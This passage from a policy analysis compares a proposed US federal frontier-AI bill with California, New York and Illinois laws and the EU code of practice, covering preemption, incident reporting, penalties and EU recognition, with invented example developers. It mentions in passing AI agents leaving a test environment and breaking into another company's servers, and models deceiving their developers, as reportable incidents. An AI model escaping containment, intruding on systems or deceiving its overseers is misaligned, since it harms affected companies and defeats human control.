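California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, since it relies on general law about public nuisance and deceptive promises. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, because they are outside the three areas. California's law on training data, which does not concern catastrophic risk, would probably also survive.

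The word "new" in section 9 could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect in January 2026. A developer could reply that a duty is new if federal law does not already contain it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names all three existing laws as targets, so the sponsors clearly meant to override them. But a court interprets the statute's text and need not follow a sponsor's summary.

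The override may also cover companies that have no federal duties. Ashdown, the invented developer, trained its model with 3×10^25 operations, which is below the bill's threshold of 10^26. California's AB 1 would cover Ashdown, but section 9 of the bill bars state rules on reporting safety incidents involving "an AI model" and sets no minimum size. California might therefore be unable to require an incident report from Ashdown, even though no federal law would require one. The effect on transparency rules is less clear, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

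### A gap between the override and the new duties

The states would lose their powers before the federal duties replaced them. If the bill, as introduced, became law on 1 March 2027, Section 9 would apply at once because it has no later start date. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to create a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit.

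For up to a year, no American law would require those frameworks. Companies that sell in Europe would still have to give one to the AI Office, so during that year Californians would depend on a document they cannot see. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could ensure this by adding one sentence to section 9.

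A court might also strike down the federal transparency duties, for example on free-speech grounds, while the ban on state transparency laws remains, possibly permanently. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that nothing in the bill ties the two together. A court might instead decide that Congress would never have wanted one without the other, and strike down both.

### How close the FRONTIER Act comes to the EU's code

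The table compares the bill as introduced with the state laws and the code. "Very large" developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, under the AI Act |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | No report | Report within 72 hours | Report within 5 days |
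| Loss of control that injures nobody | No report, unless the model also deceives its developer | Report within 72 hours | No clear category |
| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Licensed assessor at least every six months, for very large developers | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Unredacted framework for the regulator | Not required | Required | Required |
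| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The bill would correct the most obvious weakness in the states' definition of an incident. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Because the bill does not define loss of control, OpenAI could have argued that a model leaving a test environment in May did not yet qualify. That argument would have been much harder to make once agents had broken into another company's servers.

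The daily penalty would also bring American fines closer to European ones. Corley, with $10 billion in revenue, could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU. Under the bill, one violation would have to continue for 300 days to cost as much.

The bill is weaker than the code on whether a company may release a risky model. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks and recommend corrections. Corley would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about those recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. Under the code, a company should not go ahead until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

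The Commerce Department would have a stronger emergency power. It could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied the order could pay up to $10 million a day. The department could even stop an American company from using the model inside its own offices in California. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but it cannot prevent that internal use.

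A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. The gap between the American and European thresholds would therefore stay the same or grow until Congress changed the law.

### The position in December 2026

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed in September that the bill had been pending in two House committees since 23 July. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

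Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

Until January 2029, those changes would need either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress to overrule his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass the light-touch override the White House asked for, and the White House is unlikely to accept strict federal duties that leave stricter state laws in place.

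A compromise might look like the original FRONTIER Act, in which developers accept real duties and get one national rule. Trahan's November revision makes that compromise harder because it would impose the duties without the national rule. The most likely result in 2027 seems to be no federal statute, although another incident like the one at Hugging Face could change that quickly.

### Four outcomes for alignment with the EU

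A federal law could change companies' duties under US law, but those that offer models in the EU would still have to obey the AI Act in all four cases below.

| Outcome | Closest proposal | State frontier-safety duties | State equivalence clauses | American body that could work with the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with few duties | White House recommendations of March 2026 | Void | No use | A federal agency with little to enforce |
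| Ceiling with duties like the code's | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Mostly void | No use for the duties that are void | Commerce Department |
| Floor | Trahan's revision of November 2026 | In force where stricter | Useful | Commerce Department and the states |
| No statute | Present position | In force | Usable only if a federal agency writes a suitable rule or guidance | States, within constitutional limits |

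#### A ceiling with few duties

If federal law preempted all the duties in state frontier-AI laws, the states would have nothing left to align with the EU's code of practice, and equivalence clauses would be useless.

The code would become the only detailed set of frontier-safety rules that most of these companies follow, and it might not cover models they release only in the United States. The federal government could ask the EU to recognise American compliance, but companies would have almost no American frontier-safety rules to comply with.

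#### A ceiling with duties like the code's

One legislature and one agency, instead of three states, would be responsible for aligning US rules with the EU's. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so it could respond to a revised EU code faster than three state legislatures could. The bill also lets the department set the format of reports, so it could accept the European model report with a short American supplement, or use the same incident form as the AI Office.

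Combining the outside assessments would save the most work. The bill requires an assessor's report at least every six months, and the code requires outsiders to evaluate a company's most capable models about as often. If the AI Office accepted the same organisation's work, Corley could give one outside team access to its systems and send the results to both regulators. The American assessor judges the company's whole risk management while the European evaluator tests the model, but a competent team could do both.

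Under federal preemption, the states would lose the power to correct federal mistakes, and some differences from the EU's rules would remain. No state could require companies to report on manipulation as a catastrophic risk, or extend its law to cover a company like Ashdown.

#### A floor

State equivalence clauses would matter most if federal law set a floor. Suppose Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's duties but let states keep stricter ones. California's Office of Emergency Services would compare the federal incident-reporting rule with the state's. The federal rule should qualify because its deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and its definition of an incident includes everything in California's and more. Corley could then declare that it relies on the federal rule and stop filing separately in California.

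New York has the same deadline as the bill and could also accept it, provided Corley sent the state a copy of each report. Illinois would be harder to satisfy, because its clause also requires federal audits to be at least as strict as its own. A federal auditor would check only whether a company had followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks the company's model reports and public statements about risk. Illinois might refuse, or accept the federal rule in place of only some duties.

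The June draft would have failed most of these tests. Its 15-day deadline was too long for New York and Illinois, and it did not cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so even California might have had to reject it. Small drafting choices in Congress would determine whether a federal floor replaces state filings or adds another filing.

A federal law that set only minimum requirements would leave states free to move towards the EU's rules. California could pass AB 1 with its European threshold, or count work done under the EU's code of practice towards any state duty that goes beyond federal law. But it could not excuse a company from its federal duties, even if the company followed the code fully.

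#### No statute

The three state laws would stay in force, and any alignment with the EU would come from state legislatures. The equivalence clauses could not be used until a federal agency, such as CAISI, wrote a suitable reporting standard. Nothing in White House policy so far suggests that the administration wants to help the states this way.

Legislators considering the code would also have to accept the risk that Congress might override their work within a few years. That risk favours cheap changes, such as a shared incident form, which would be useful under any later federal law. A new state office for interpreting European rules would be a riskier investment.

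### The case for one national rule

In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, the bill's sponsors present it as "a single, clear national standard" and an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Supporters of the June draft similarly believe that consistent national rules would help innovation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The saving in paperwork is probably too small to be a strong reason for preemption.

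One better reason for federal preemption is that a frontier model can cause harm anywhere in the country, so people's protection should not depend on what three legislatures decide. Another is that the federal government can test models against classified information about weapons, suspend a model nationwide, and license a group of assessors that every developer must use. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million and the roughly $2.8 million that California planned to spend on enforcing SB 53.

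A national rule would also be easier to correct. Congress could fix a weak definition of an incident with a single amendment, without waiting for three state legislatures, and an agency with power to write regulations might be able to fix it without Congress.

But most of these benefits do not require a ceiling. The federal government could license assessors, test models and issue emergency orders while the states kept their laws. A ceiling adds only a guarantee that no state will go further than federal law. Developers might value that guarantee because states could impose contradictory duties, but Congress could override those duties without overriding every stricter state rule.

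### The case for state authority

Carson described state lawmakers of the past two decades as "a backstop for tech accountability", and the frontier laws fit that description because states acted when Congress had not. SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill.

A single federal regulator is also a single point of failure, as Trahan's office acknowledged when it explained why the June draft let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act also lets them enforce its rules, but if the federal attorney general sues a company, states cannot start their own case over the same violation, and any case they have already started must wait. An administration that disliked strict enforcement could file a modest suit against Corley, settle it for a small sum, and leave California unable to pursue the violation.

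State attorneys general could enforce the minimum requirements, but an official who answers to the Secretary of Commerce would write them. If that official wrote weak requirements, the attorneys general could enforce only those. If federal law merely set a floor, a state could respond by keeping or adding its own requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a middle position, in which Congress overrides state law only if the federal framework meets minimum conditions, and only for the function that federal law takes over. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from other lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this in scope, but its override would begin before most of its duties. The June draft's three-year limit on the override would also be worth restoring. Congress could renew the override if the federal rules worked well; otherwise, the states would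 get their powers back without having to win a vote.

### Who could negotiate recognition with the EU

The federal government is the natural partner for a formal agreement with the EU because it can sign one without the constitutional doubts that a deal between California and the Commission would raise. It could also sign the confidentiality agreement that the Commission needs before sharing companies' secrets. There is a precedent in medicine, where American and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, which avoids duplicate inspections.

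That kind of agreement works because both sides inspect factories to similar standards. The United States has no national standard for frontier AI, so the EU would have little reason to trust American compliance. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would supply that standard. But the bill as introduced has no equivalence clause and does not authorise the Commerce Department to accept compliance with the code in place of a federal duty. If Congress wants to allow recognition, it should add that power and require the department to find first that the European rule is at least as strict, as California requires for federal rules.

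An agreement would also need the President's support. The present administration has shown little interest in adopting European rules, and under a federal ceiling its refusal would bind every state. A state that keeps its own law can pass a statute recognising work done under the EU code, without negotiating an agreement. Recognition by California would save companies less than a full agreement between the US and the EU, but it could begin in 2028 whoever is President.
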